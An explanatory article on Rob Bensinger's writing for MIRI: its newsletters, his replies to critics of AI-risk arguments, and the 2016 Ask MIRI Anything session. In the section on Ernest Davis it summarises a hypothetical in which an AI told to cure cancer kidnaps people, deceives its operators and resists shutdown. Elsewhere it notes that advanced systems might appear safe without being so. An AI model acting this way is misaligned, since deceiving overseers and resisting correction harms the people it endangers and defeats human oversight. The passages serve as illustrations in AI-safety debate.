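# Rob Bensinger's explanatory writing for MIRI: the blog, the newsletter and the 2016 Ask MIRI Anything session

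## What did Bensinger do at MIRI, and what was in its newsletter?

Rob Bensinger is a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI. He joined in 2013 and spent the following years explaining the institute's work to outsiders. He put together its monthly newsletter, announced its papers on its blog, replied to some of its critics and took questions from donors. This writing uses two terms throughout. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can reason and plan across most domains, unlike a narrow system built for one task, such as playing chess. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

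### MIRI from 2013 to 2017

Eliezer Yudkowsky, still MIRI's best-known researcher, founded the institute in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its original purpose was to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, on the assumption that greater intelligence would also make an AI more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, which it then called the "Friendly AI" problem. For years afterwards it put much of its effort into finding an audience, mainly through an annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

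In early 2013 the institute took its present name and announced, in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013), that it would do much less public outreach and concentrate on mathematical research. Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director, doubted that more outreach would add much, and pointed out that institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do it with a prestige that MIRI could not match. Mathematical research could also involve outsiders more easily, because a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without first accepting the whole case for AI risk. Muehlhauser had a recent example in Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, who had commented on a draft result within hours of its appearing on MIRI's blog.

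Bensinger arrived in the year MIRI cut back on outreach, the kind of work he would later be known for. In MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), Muehlhauser reported that outreach had declined again while the full-time research staff had grown from one to four. He listed a series of Bensinger's blog posts as a "semi-technical" research report.

Muehlhauser left in mid-2015 for GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher who had come from Google, took over as executive director on 1 June. Both men wrote about the handover on the institute's blog, in posts that precede MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*. Muehlhauser signed the June newsletter, and Bensinger took over the next month. In *July 2015 Newsletter*, Bensinger (2015) introduced himself to subscribers as Outreach Coordinator and promised to keep them up to date on MIRI and on relevant news. By October 2016 his title was Research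 Communications Manager, which fits the job better, since MIRI's staff page describes him as communicating background and updates about its research and strategy.

### The two research agendas

Most of the research that Bensinger had to explain was not about any AI system that existed at the time. In late 2014 and early 2015 MIRI published its agent foundations agenda, a programme on the mathematics of reliable reasoning and decision-making. Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, summarised it under three headings in MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016).

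"High reliability" takes in four problems:

- Logical uncertainty: how to hold sensible beliefs about mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them.
- Naturalized induction: how an agent can learn about a world when the agent is itself a physical part of that world.
- Decision theory: what it means to choose well, including against opponents who can read one's source code.
- Vingean reflection: how a system can trust a successor that reasons better than it does, and whose particular moves it therefore cannot predict.

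"Error tolerance" covers designs that stay safe when the designers have made mistakes. Its central idea is corrigibility, which means that a system doesn't resist when people correct it or shut it down. "Value specification" is the problem of stating human values in a form that a machine can pursue.

Bourgon also judged that the year's progress on logical uncertainty and naturalized induction had exceeded expectations. Work on decision theory and Vingean reflection had gone about as planned, progress on error tolerance had fallen short of expectations, and value specification, a low priority, had advanced little. The most abstract work was therefore the furthest along, while the areas a newcomer would most readily connect with AI safety, stopping a machine and specifying its goals, had advanced least.

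In mid-2016 MIRI added the machine learning agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", on aligning systems similar to modern learned ones. Bourgon expected error tolerance and value specification to get more attention under it. Bensinger told subscribers in the August newsletter that half the research team would move to the new agenda and half would stay with agent foundations. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI risk, reprinted the issue as *MIRI August 2016 Newsletter* (2016). The team was small, with six research fellows listed on the page for MIRI's graduate seminar that autumn.

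### Logical induction

The same August issue had a line promising "a breakthrough in logical uncertainty". The breakthrough was logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them.

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, introduced the subject by asking for the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π. In ordinary probability theory, a reasoner who knows what π is should be certain of the digit, because it follows from the definition. But nobody has computed it, so the sensible position is to give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10 per cent. The hard part is explaining in general what makes such a probability sensible.

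Bourgon described two demands on an answer. First, probabilities should respect known logical relations. If a computation cannot output both a 3 and a 7, the probabilities of those two outcomes must add up to at most 1. Second, probabilities should follow observed patterns. After seeing enough digits of π, a reasoner should expect 8s and 3s equally often, even though no one has proved that the digits are evenly spread. During 2015, MIRI's researchers found a separate algorithm for each demand, but the two algorithms seemed incompatible.

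*Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, combined the demands by treating beliefs as prices. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives a statement a 50 per cent probability must be ready to buy or sell its share at 50 cents. Roughly, the reasoner must set its prices so that no trader with a limited amount to lose and a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits over time.

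The digits of π show how this one rule does both jobs. Suppose sevens turn up one time in ten, but the reasoner keeps pricing "the next digit is a 7" at 15 cents. A trader can keep selling that share, pay out a dollar on a tenth of the sales, and clear about 5 cents a share forever. Or suppose the reasoner prices "it is a 3" and "it is a 7" at 60 cents each for the same digit. A trader can sell one of each for $1.20 and never owe more than $1, because the digit can't be both. To keep both traders from profiting forever, the reasoner has to bring its prices into line with the pattern and with the logic.

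The rule forbids only unlimited profits, so it constrains the reasoner in the long run but permits bad prices on any given day. Soares, who announced the result in MIRI's *New paper* (2016), called the algorithm computable "though inefficient". It is a theory of good guessing and was never meant to be run on hard conjectures.

### Two issues of the newsletter

Under Bensinger, the newsletter settled into three fixed sections: research updates, general updates, and news and links. MIRI (2015) posted the December issue on December 3, 2015, and the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI's December Newsletter Is Live* includes all twelve items.

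Four of them are research updates. Bensinger named two papers that a workshop had accepted, "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" and "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization". He linked to a summary of recent work at AI Impacts, a MIRI-supported project on forecasting. He listed four posts from the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI had set up that year as a discussion site for alignment researchers. He also reported that Scott Garrabrant, later the lead author of the logical induction paper, was joining the staff.

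The next three items were about MIRI itself: the winter fundraiser, the republication of an older paper on the history of failed AI predictions, and a week's visit to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group around the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Five more items covered outside news. Cambridge was launching a $15 million centre on the long-term impact of AI. Two institutes were advertising research jobs. Bostrom had made *Foreign Policy*'s list of 100 global thinkers, and had written on AI safety for the *Washington Post* with two AI researchers. The last item linked to Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, explaining why general AI might be dangerous even without an "intelligence explosion", the runaway self-improvement that many people thought was the only worry.

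MIRI's *October 2016 Newsletter* (2016), dated October 9, follows the same format but opens with an announcement. "Our big announcement this month", Bensinger began, was the logical induction paper. He summarized it in one sentence, saying that the algorithm learns to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, facts about the world and claims about itself "in a way that outpaces deduction". The summary is accurate but very compressed. Subscribers had to follow the link to learn that "outpaces deduction" means the algorithm comes to believe provable statements well before the proofs arrive. Bensinger also left out Soares's qualification, "though inefficient".

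The remaining items are in Future of Life Institute's *MIRI October 2016 Newsletter* (2016). Under research, Bensinger pointed to discussions of the paper on two well-known academic blogs, four forum posts working out its consequences (one was titled "The Set of Logical Inductors Is Not Convex"), and three pieces at AI Impacts. The general updates were mostly about money and standing. They included a long fundraising post and a 12 October question session on the Effective Altruism Forum, the online home of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and a one-year grant of $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to that movement. Eight outside links followed, including a *New Yorker* profile of Sam Altman, a TED talk by Sam Harris, Google's advances in machine translation, a debate between two economists on automation and jobs, and the new Partnership on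 AI, which five large technology companies had formed to develop best practices.

A regular reader of these issues would have known the small world of AI safety rather well: who had hired whom, which institutes existed, where the money came from, and when applications closed. The reader would have learned much less about the ideas. For example, subscribers got only the title and venue of a paper on quantilizers, though the idea takes just a sentence to explain. A quantilizer is a system that picks at random from among its better options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, on the theory that a badly stated goal does the most damage at the very top score. Bensinger also left "corrigibility" and "superrationality" unexplained, and wrote "IAFF" for the forum without spelling it out. He took it as agreed that AI is dangerous, and neither issue contains an argument for it.

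His opinions show only in occasional adjectives. He called the Partnership on AI "a promising development", and in the August issue he described US regulators' call for the swift deployment of self-driving cars the same way. The second remark fits poorly with the view that MIRI is hostile to AI in general.

### The rest of his posts

Bensinger posted much more to the blog than the newsletter, though most of it was also news and announcements. In a sample of 38 of his posts from March 2015 to early 2017, about two-thirds are either newsletters or notices of new papers and reports. Most of the others are fundraising updates, event announcements, a call for interns, and links to other people's writing, such as the journalist John Horgan's interview with Yudkowsky. In three posts, all from the summer of 2015, Bensinger makes a case or answers objections at length. His replies to critics of the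 case for AI risk are therefore a small part of his output by number, though not necessarily by importance.

The typical notice names the authors and venue, gives a line or two of context and quotes the abstract. In his notice of the quantilizers paper, for instance, Bensinger introduces it as "an error-tolerant framework for software agents", which is more help than the newsletter gave. Some notices go further. The one for a paper on machine-checked self-reference, in MIRI's *New paper*, has footnotes on the set theory involved and a paragraph on what the researchers would try next.

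Two notices cover historical reports by Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts, on episodes that people cite as precedents for acting early on a dangerous technology. These were the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA and the physicist Leó Szilárd's warnings about nuclear weapons. The Asilomar notice is Bensinger's summarising at its best, because it reports findings that don't particularly help MIRI's case. The conference responded to immediate dangers, so it is a weak precedent for preparing decades ahead, and those dangers turned out to be "effectively nonexistent". The conference did seem to improve laboratory safety, and it may have headed off regulation, but Grace left open whether that was good. Bensinger added that nobody had separately vetted these conclusions.

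Public policy came up less often. In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held workshops on AI and invited comments. MIRI sent in recommendations that summer, and Bensinger wrote a post on the consultation in October. He also wrote the post announcing MIRI's machine learning agenda. In it he described the earlier programme in language that was hard to follow without already knowing the work: "formalizing optimal reasoning for bounded, reflective decision-theoretic agents embedded in their environment".

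Authorship is complicated because Bensinger often wrote as "we", on behalf of colleagues, and helped with texts that other people signed. Bourgon thanked him for "substantial contributions" to the 2015 review. The Future of Life Institute's *MIRI News* (2015) excerpts the September 2015 newsletter, in which the writer, presumably Bensinger, says that "Nate Soares and I" wrote that summer's series of posts on MIRI's strategy.

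### How many people read it

MIRI's newsletter did not have many readers, judging by the published figures. Muehlhauser reported 9,152 subscribers in January 2013 and 10,024 that December in MIRI's *2013 in Review*. The website had about 28,600 unique visitors a month. These figures predate Bensinger's newsletter, and the 2014 and 2015 reviews contain no subscriber counts, so the size of his readership is unknown. The Future of Life Institute's reprints must have added some readers. One of them, *Why MIRI Matters and Other MIRI News* (2016), gives a sense of the number of MIRI's closest supporters. It reprints the January 2016 issue, in which Bensinger thanked the 176 people who had given $351,411 to the winter fundraiser.

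Muehlhauser had also asked new donors and researchers how they first came across MIRI. The most common answer was Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, followed by his essays on rationality. Muehlhauser thought MIRI's social media was useful for keeping existing supporters in touch, but not for winning new ones. The newsletter probably served the same purpose, which would explain how Bensinger could leave so much unsaid in it.

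Bensinger was still signing the newsletter a decade later. He and a newer colleague, Alana Horowitz Friedman, signed no. 125, which MIRI (2026) published on 19 March 2026, and the June issue, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). By then MIRI had returned to outreach. It was campaigning for a global halt to frontier AI development, and its communications team had just grown from five people to thirteen. Bensinger had asked subscribers for donations and pointed them to research jobs in 2015 and 2016, but in 2026 he and Friedman asked them to buy cinema tickets for a documentary about AI, join a march in San Francisco and contact their political representatives.

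## How did he answer critics of the case for AI risk?

Bensinger wrote his two most detailed replies to critics in January and February 2015, some months before he took over the newsletter. Both defend Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which argued that an AI able to do research might improve itself until it far outperformed people, who could then be unable to correct it if its goals were wrong. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking voiced similar worries, and several scientists and philosophers answered that there was nothing to worry about. Bensinger wrote a third reply in August 2015, to a journalist who thought AI risk was a poor use of charitable money.

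### Timelines

In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told readers to relax. He attributed the alarm to a misunderstanding of recent progress and of how far researchers were from building anything with intentions, kind or cruel. His best argument was a comparison with flight. Winged aircraft had existed for more than a century, but engineers at MIT had only recently made one land on a branch as birds do. Faster computers helped, but the main work was understanding the mathematics of a stalling wing. Brooks expected that computing power would likewise be no substitute for the ideas needed to build intelligence, which nobody yet had.

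He also cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts and non-experts had made much the same predictions, with a strong bias towards dates 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing. He thought that, with great luck, we might have AI with "the intentionality of a lizard" in thirty years.

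Bensinger's reply for MIRI, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, accepts the point about flight but says it applies to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had extrapolated from computing power to human-level AI in about 2029, and not to Bostrom, who had made no such extrapolation. Bensinger cited a 2013 survey that asked the most cited AI researchers when AI would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10 per cent chance by 2024, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2070. Bostrom thought these dates were too early, or at least that the researchers had given too little probability to very late ones. Yudkowsky (2015) likewise said in *The Value Loading Problem* that his concern about superintelligence did not mean he expected it soon.

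Bensinger also pointed out that Brooks contradicted himself by arguing that nobody can predict when human-level AI will arrive and then confidently predicting that it was very far off. He paraphrased this as "We have no idea when AGI will arrive! Relax!" Sotala, whose study Brooks was using, had already made the same complaint in a comment on the article. Bensinger compared our position to that of someone in 1850, who could sensibly doubt that anyone would build an aeroplane within 60 years but had no grounds for saying it would take centuries. He added that we might instead be like someone in 1750.

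Uncertainty alone does not show that anyone should start work now. Bensinger also argued that safety usually lags behind capability, so learning that AGI was 200 years away would be little comfort if safe AGI was 250 years away. This argument depends on early work being useful. As an example, he pointed to cryptographers, who have prepared defences against quantum computers that don't exist yet. But cryptographers know fairly precisely what a quantum computer would be able to do, whereas in 2015 nobody knew what an AGI would look like.

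Bensinger also thought Brooks confused AGI with narrow AI, and wrote that nobody was worried about "a conspiracy of roombas and chatterbots". Brooks thought people really were confusing the two. He said so again in an essay for Edge, an online magazine that in January 2015 published nearly 200 answers to the question of what to think about machines that think. He argued that when people saw an AI label a photograph correctly, they assumed it knew everything that a person who could do the same would know. He compared them to someone who sees a more efficient car engine and expects a warp drive.

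That essay is one of 32 by computer scientists and software engineers that Bensinger (2015) excerpted in *What to think about machines that think*, for readers who did not want to read the whole 541-page book version. The Future of Life Institute republished his selection that November. MIRI advisers or staff contributed to four of the 32. Many of the rest were sceptical, but he did not reply to most of these.

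Later progress in language models has weakened both men's views of narrow AI. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 essay, the best language models were barely coherent in 2019 but answered questions fluently by early 2023. General-purpose systems grew out of a narrow task, predicting text, which counts against Brooks's engine comparison and makes Bensinger's chatterbots an unlucky example. Bensinger did allow in a footnote that progress towards AGI would probably need better narrow methods.

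### Danger without malice

John Searle, a philosopher best known for arguing that running a program is not enough to produce a mind, reviewed *Superintelligence* in the *New York Review of Books* of 9 October 2014. He argued that fear of a malicious machine makes sense only if the malice is real, and that it cannot be real without consciousness. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes him as saying that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle granted that a conscious programmer could build robots that kill people on sight, but he said computers would not set out to do it on their own, because they have no beliefs or desires to act on.

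Bensinger answered that Bostrom's scenario involves no malice. In it, engineers build systems that get steadily better at working out which actions lead to a given result and at testing theories about the world. Both abilities are worth money, so companies keep improving them. A system that is good enough at both, and carries out whatever plan scores highest, could treat people as resources or competitors.

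Bensinger took the mechanism from Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. When a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values, because doing so doesn't hurt the objective and may help it slightly. For example, a program that plans a city's deliveries might be scored only on how quickly parcels arrive. Noise, fuel use and danger to pedestrians don't affect the score, so the program will increase them by any amount to save a second.

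This is a good answer to Searle. A chess program has no motivation to win, in his sense of the word, but it wins anyway. He had also conceded that an unconscious machine can kill when someone programs it to, and Russell's argument extends this point to harm that nobody intended. The argument doesn't settle whether planning systems will ever be capable enough for such mistakes to be catastrophic. Brooks doubted that they would, and this question was the main subject of Bensinger's next exchange.

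### What could a faster mind do?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected that Bostrom treated intelligence as a single quantity that could grow without limit and that brought power with it. He pointed out that elephants have much bigger brains than mice but are not superintelligent by comparison, and that squirrels are faster than turtles but do not dominate them. He also argued that nobody knows what makes Einstein cleverer than the village idiot, so nobody can say how hard it would be to surpass Einstein by the same margin.

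In MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, Bensinger first complained that Davis had made Bostrom's claims stronger than they were. Bostrom never wrote that intelligence could be infinite, and he offered his equations only as illustrations. Bensinger then replaced the question of whether intelligence brings power with five narrower ones:

1. Will the first superintelligent AI come from systems that improve themselves?
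2. If so, how much of the improvement will come from an ability, such as programming, that makes further improvement of the same ability easier?
3. Will those gains accelerate, or keep stalling?
4. If they accelerate, will other abilities that matter more, such as strategy or persuasion, improve too, or will they lag far behind?
5. How long will the whole process take: decades, months or hours?

None of these questions depends on a single scale of intelligence, so that part of Davis's objection fails. The list also shows how many things have to be true for the case for AI risk to hold. Bensinger reported Bostrom's view that a fast or moderately fast intelligence explosion was likely, but did not argue for an answer to each question. Davis's doubts fit best under the fourth, because a machine could become a brilliant programmer and still be poor at getting people to do what it wants.

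Bensinger did argue at length about speed. Bostrom had written that a mind a million times faster than a brain was physically possible, since signals can travel at the speed of light and transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. By Bensinger's figures, such a mind would make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour, 2,700 years in a day and 250,000 in three months. Davis had said that running faster only saves time, and Bensinger replied that saving this much time would be an enormous practical advantage.

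The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the speed of thought, not of research. Bensinger acknowledged this in a footnote, where he wrote that if a discovery needs a huge particle accelerator, somebody has to build it first, and people can monitor and regulate the work in the meantime. The caveat is more important than its place in a footnote suggests. Suppose a ten-year project consists of eight years of thinking and two years of waiting for experiments. A mind a million times faster would do the thinking in about four minutes but still wait two years, so the whole project would go only five times faster. Software and mathematics need less waiting than biology or engineering, so the original example is most convincing for those fields.

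Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author, raised a different difficulty in his Edge essay, that intelligence does not help with every problem. He had spent an hour thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and was fairly sure that someone thinking a thousand times faster would not have found one either. Some problems are also too large for any realistic amount of computing, however clever the method. Norvig agreed that intelligence helps with many other problems, so his point limits Bensinger's conclusion but does not refute it.

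Davis had not changed his mind by August 2019, when Robert Long interviewed him for AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*. He said that Bostrom and Yudkowsky believed "if you're smart enough you get to be God". He suggested that if a genius from 2019 were put in a Neolithic village, the villagers could still kill him. Long mentioned a reply to Davis's review in which someone claimed they could gain a lot of power in ancient Rome just by knowing more than the Romans. Davis had either missed or forgotten the reply.

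The reply was Bensinger's, but a note to the interview explains that Long had misremembered it. Bensinger's time traveller goes back a thousand years with all the modern knowledge *and technologies* he wants, and the technologies make a large difference. A traveller with a machine gun and antibiotics might well come to dominate the eleventh century, but he has been given equipment that a fast-thinking AI would have to invent, build and pay for. Davis's story makes things too easy for the villagers, because his genius has only his brain, while an AI would start out in a world full of factories and computer networks. Bensinger and Davis disagreed about how quickly thinking can produce equipment, and neither story settles that.

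In the same interview, Davis said that it was not very difficult to design an AI that people could switch off. His two exceptions were a system that had become too disruptive to stop, such as one running the power grid, and one that someone had deliberately built to resist. MIRI's 2015 post *Powerful planners, not sentient software* describes a third case. A system told to cure cancer finds that the quickest method involves kidnapping people for experiments, foresees that its operators would shut it down, and deceives them until it can resist. The example shows how resistance could arise without anyone intending it, but not how likely that is. A colleague of Bensinger's probably wrote the post, since it is missing from his author archive for that summer and MIRI's September newsletter lists it without an author.

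Davis put the chance that autonomous AI would be one of humanity's major problems within two hundred years at less than one in a hundred, and was much more worried about people misusing AI. He said he would be surprised if AI matched people in all areas within 50 years. He also named some results that would impress him, including a program that could read a simple story and answer questions about it, which language models now do routinely. Davis had said that startling progress in understanding would change his timeline and make the safety problem harder, so by his own standard, his estimate of less than one in a hundred needs revising.

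### Understanding morality without adopting it

Davis's second argument in the 2015 review was that ethics should be one of the easier problems in AI. He reasoned that Bostrom's superintelligence is a master manipulator, and that nobody can manipulate people well without understanding what they consider moral. Davis could not see why it would be technically difficult to get a machine that already understands morality to behave morally.

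Bensinger answered that an AI could understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. The same distinction applies to Davis's 2019 remark that an AI with common sense would realise there was no point in turning the world into paperclips. The AI would realise that *people* see no point in it, but whether this affected its behaviour would depend on what it was trying to do.

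So knowledge of morality isn't enough. Davis had asked why the remaining step should be hard once a machine had that knowledge, and Bensinger replied that the difficulty is trust. If the designers ask the machine to work out what is right and then act on the answer, they need some way to tell whether the answer is honest. They can check a machine's vision by looking at a picture and seeing whether the machine has described it correctly. Ethics is harder to check because people disagree about it, both in theory and in particular cases. A machine that gets ethics wrong may also be just as powerful as one that gets it right.

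Davis had suggested using admirable dead people as a standard, and Bensinger considered the idea with Gandhi as the example. If programmers instruct the AI before it is intelligent enough to understand "do what Gandhi would want", they have to define "Gandhi" and "want" in code themselves, and will probably make mistakes. If they wait until it can understand, they need some other safeguard to make it obey.

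This shows that the problem is real, but not that it is as hard as MIRI believed. In 2019 Davis took a more modest position that was harder to answer. He said that nobody has to solve ethics, only to make sure that machines understand it well enough to avoid "spectacularly foolish and evil things". Bensinger's objection about checking is weaker against this, because people agree much more about atrocities than about ethics in general. However, a machine that understands what it should avoid still has to avoid it, and this gap between understanding and behaviour was also central to a 2023 dispute over how much language models had done to solve value specification.

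### AI that speeds up AI research

Bensinger returned to self-improvement on 3 August 2015 in "When AI Accelerates AI", a post for MIRI's summer fundraiser. He addressed the reasonable objection that the earlier people start safety work, the more likely they are to work on the wrong thing. He replied that waiting was dangerous because progress would probably speed up around the time AI reached human ability in science.

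He gave four reasons. AI that can automate science can also automate AI research. If AGI is very hard to build, other technologies that speed up research may well arrive first. Progress may come in jumps, and a breakthrough that follows years of cheaper hardware could immediately use a great deal of computing power. Finally, success attracts money. He worried that AGI might look just as distant as before until shortly before it arrived, but he was not arguing that it was close. Two of his reasons, the difficulty of the problem and the unevenness of progress, are compatible with AGI being further away than most researchers expect.

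Safety research could speed up too, as interest grows or as AI systems start doing it. Bensinger thought this would take special effort, because investment in capabilities would grow at the same time and advanced systems would have reasons to look safe whether or not they were. Thomas Dietterich, another of the computer scientists in the Edge collection, was less worried. He thought an intelligence explosion would become dangerous only when a system could give autonomy and resources to the new systems it designed, and engineers routinely limit the resources of new devices. Setting such limits is sound advice, but it works only if everyone follows it, including companies racing each other.

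### High probability or Pascal's mugging?

Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, accepted much of effective altruism but thought that AI risk was leading it astray. He attended the movement's conference at Google's Mountain View offices, held from 31 July to 2 August 2015, and described it in an article that NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) reprinted in part. According to the excerpts in *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021), people there told him that even "infinitesimally increasing the odds" of a vast future population would save more lives than fighting poverty. Matthews replied that this logic could justify almost anything.

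The vast population came from Bostrom, who had estimated that the future could hold 10<sup>52</sup> human lives of a hundred years each. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Alexander, 2015) quotes Matthews's calculation with that number. If $1,000 given to MIRI reduces the chance of extinction by 10<sup>−17</sup>, it saves 10<sup>52</sup> × 10<sup>−17</sup> = 10<sup>35</sup> lives on average, and no other charity can compete. But if the true reduction is nearly fifty orders of magnitude smaller, the donation saves far less than one life. Matthews did not believe anyone could tell the two cases apart.

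This kind of reasoning is called Pascal's mugging, the error of basing a decision on a tiny probability of a vast payoff. The name comes from an imaginary unarmed mugger who promises an enormous reward in return for your wallet. However little you believe him, he can keep raising the promised reward until handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it.

In MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism*, dated 28 August, Bensinger said that Matthews had misunderstood MIRI's position. He wrote that its staff thought an AI catastrophe was highly probable if nobody acted to prevent it, and that they would have turned to other problems if they had thought it very unlikely. He told effective altruists who disagreed about where AI was heading to expect to work on something else, and said that nobody should donate to MIRI "just in case". The post states MIRI's view clearly, and a 2013 quotation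 from Yudkowsky shows that the view predated the dispute. Neither shows that Matthews misreported the people he met, and Bensinger didn't say that he had. Alexander was slightly less categorical, writing that the AI risk movement did not depend on the argument from small probabilities or use it "very often".

Bensinger then qualified the claim. Catastrophe was highly probable *conditional on* AI research continuing on its current trajectory, and need not be if the field made alignment one of its main concerns. The overall risk is therefore an average of two cases:

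P(catastrophe) = P(no change) × P(catastrophe if no change) + P(change) × P(catastrophe if change)

He gave no figures. In an invented example, the risk is 60 per cent without a change and 10 per cent with one, and the two cases are equally likely, so the overall risk is 35 per cent. Each percentage point added to the chance of a change then reduces the overall risk by half a point. The qualification is essential to his case, because a catastrophe that nobody could prevent would be no reason to give MIRI money. It also makes the prediction hard to test. If the field takes up alignment and nothing terrible happens, Bensinger could have been right or wrong about the original danger.

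Bensinger compared a single donation to one of the monthly payments into a child's college fund, as opposed to one of a series of lottery tickets. No particular $100 will change the child's prospects much, but saving is still sensible. The comparison is too favorable to MIRI, because money in a college fund adds up predictably and a parent can check the balance, whereas research may contribute nothing if it turns out to be the wrong research.

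On a panel at the conference, Bostrom had said that people had a "low" probability of making a difference to AI risk, and Matthews and others took him to mean that the whole subject was speculative. When Bensinger asked him about it, Bostrom explained that he had meant the chance that any one person in the audience would save the world, not the chance of a catastrophe. He compared working on AI risk to volunteering in a presidential election campaign, where one volunteer almost never decides the result but the volunteers together can affect who wins. Yudkowsky made the same distinction in the passage that Bensinger quoted. He argued that a small effect per dollar is unavoidable in any large effort that either succeeds or fails, and that the case for the effort becomes Pascal's wager only if the whole effort has a tiny chance of success and people use the size of the prize to end the discussion.

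A small marginal effect brings back Matthews's complaint about invented numbers, though not Pascal's mugging. Bensinger's "high probability" describes the danger, but a donor also needs to know how likely MIRI is to reduce it. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put MIRI's annual budget at about $1 million. If a year's work lowers the risk of extinction by one in ten thousand, MIRI saves a life for about $1.40, counting only the seven billion or so people then alive. If it lowers the risk by one in a billion, a life costs about $140,000.

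Alexander argued that Matthews's smallest number was absurd, because it made a donation less likely to help than a chain of freak events involving a tornado, a meteorite and two lottery wins. He was right, but neither one in ten thousand nor one in a billion is absurd, and the case for giving to MIRI is much stronger if the first is closer to the truth. Bensinger's post gives no way to choose between them, although MIRI did give some probabilities of success in its question session the following year.

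## What did MIRI say in the 2016 Ask MIRI Anything session?

On 12 October 2016, readers of the Effective Altruism Forum could ask MIRI's staff directly how much good a donation would do. MIRI (2016) had invited questions the day before and named five likely participants: Soares, Bourgon, Bensinger, Jessica Taylor (the main author of the machine learning agenda) and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (a research associate). The opening note is marked 10:04 a.m. and the closing note 10:55 p.m., so the answers came over most of a day, unless the closing time should read 10:55 a.m.

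The session was part of a fundraiser that ran from 16 September to 31 October. MIRI wanted at least $750,000, and Soares warned that a few regular donors were giving less than usual. With four days left, MIRI had raised about $384,000. Late donations brought the total to $589,248 from 251 people, about $160,000 short of the target. Gifts in November and December made up the difference.

### "Why MIRI?"

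In August 2015, Bensinger printed letters from two readers in MIRI's *Assessing our past and potential impact*. Both readers had told MIRI what its fundraising left out. Maxwell Fritz, a quantitative trader, accepted that AI was a real concern but had no idea whether MIRI was the right group to work on it. He wanted to hear from experts with no connection to MIRI, and wondered why it was short of money if so many rich people shared its worries. Tristan Tager, a graduate student in mathematics, objected that MIRI published its own papers without peer review, and asked what it would do that Google wouldn't. Bensinger left the Google question to Soares.

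Bensinger conceded that the expert assessment Fritz wanted did not exist. Many computer scientists had known about the subject for only a few months, and he advised anyone who needed a detailed independent verdict to wait a year or two. In the meantime, he pointed to MIRI's influence. The leading AI textbook cited Yudkowsky, and Stephen Hawking and three co-authors had listed MIRI among four small institutes doing serious research on long-term AI risk. Bensinger also named Bostrom, Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and the investor Jaan Tallinn as supporters. Fritz had asked for unaffiliated people, and Bensinger disclosed that all four were MIRI advisers.

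Bensinger told Tager that reviewers had more than once rejected MIRI's papers as interesting but too strangely motivated, so its researchers had started submitting versions that said less about the motivation. They had published seven peer-reviewed papers since early 2014. He also offered Soares's measure of future success. Some problems are so poorly understood that nobody could write down a solution even with unlimited computing power, while others have a known answer in principle but no practical algorithm. By this measure, MIRI makes progress when it moves problems from the first group to the second. Logical induction did this for logical uncertainty a year later.

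In the 2016 session, someone asked how a layman with only college-level mathematics should judge MIRI's work. Bensinger knew of no simple rule beyond looking for "lots of separate lines of indirect evidence", and listed ten. Seven were favourable. For example, Russell's research group was interested in some of the same problems, the Future of Life Institute had funded the agent foundations agenda, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the logical induction paper was important. The other three were unfavourable: Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that much of the agenda was relevant to safety, its reviewers had found the work leading up to logical induction unimpressive, and no leading decision theorist had publicly endorsed MIRI's decision theory.

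Charities rarely give potential donors evidence against themselves during a fundraiser. But Bensinger's list of evidence for and against MIRI is hard to weigh, partly because the items overlap. He counted in MIRI's favour that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential paper from that summer, shared some of MIRI's interests. Four of the paper's six authors were the same Open Philanthropy advisers whose doubts he had counted against MIRI.

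The favourable and unfavourable items also concern different parts of the research. Much of the outside interest was in corrigibility and in teaching machines human values, the areas where, according to Bourgon, MIRI had made the least progress in 2015. The doubts were about logical uncertainty, decision theory and Vingean reflection, on which MIRI had spent more effort. Bensinger allowed for this when he said that some parts of the research might prove useful and others not.

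### Open Philanthropy's review

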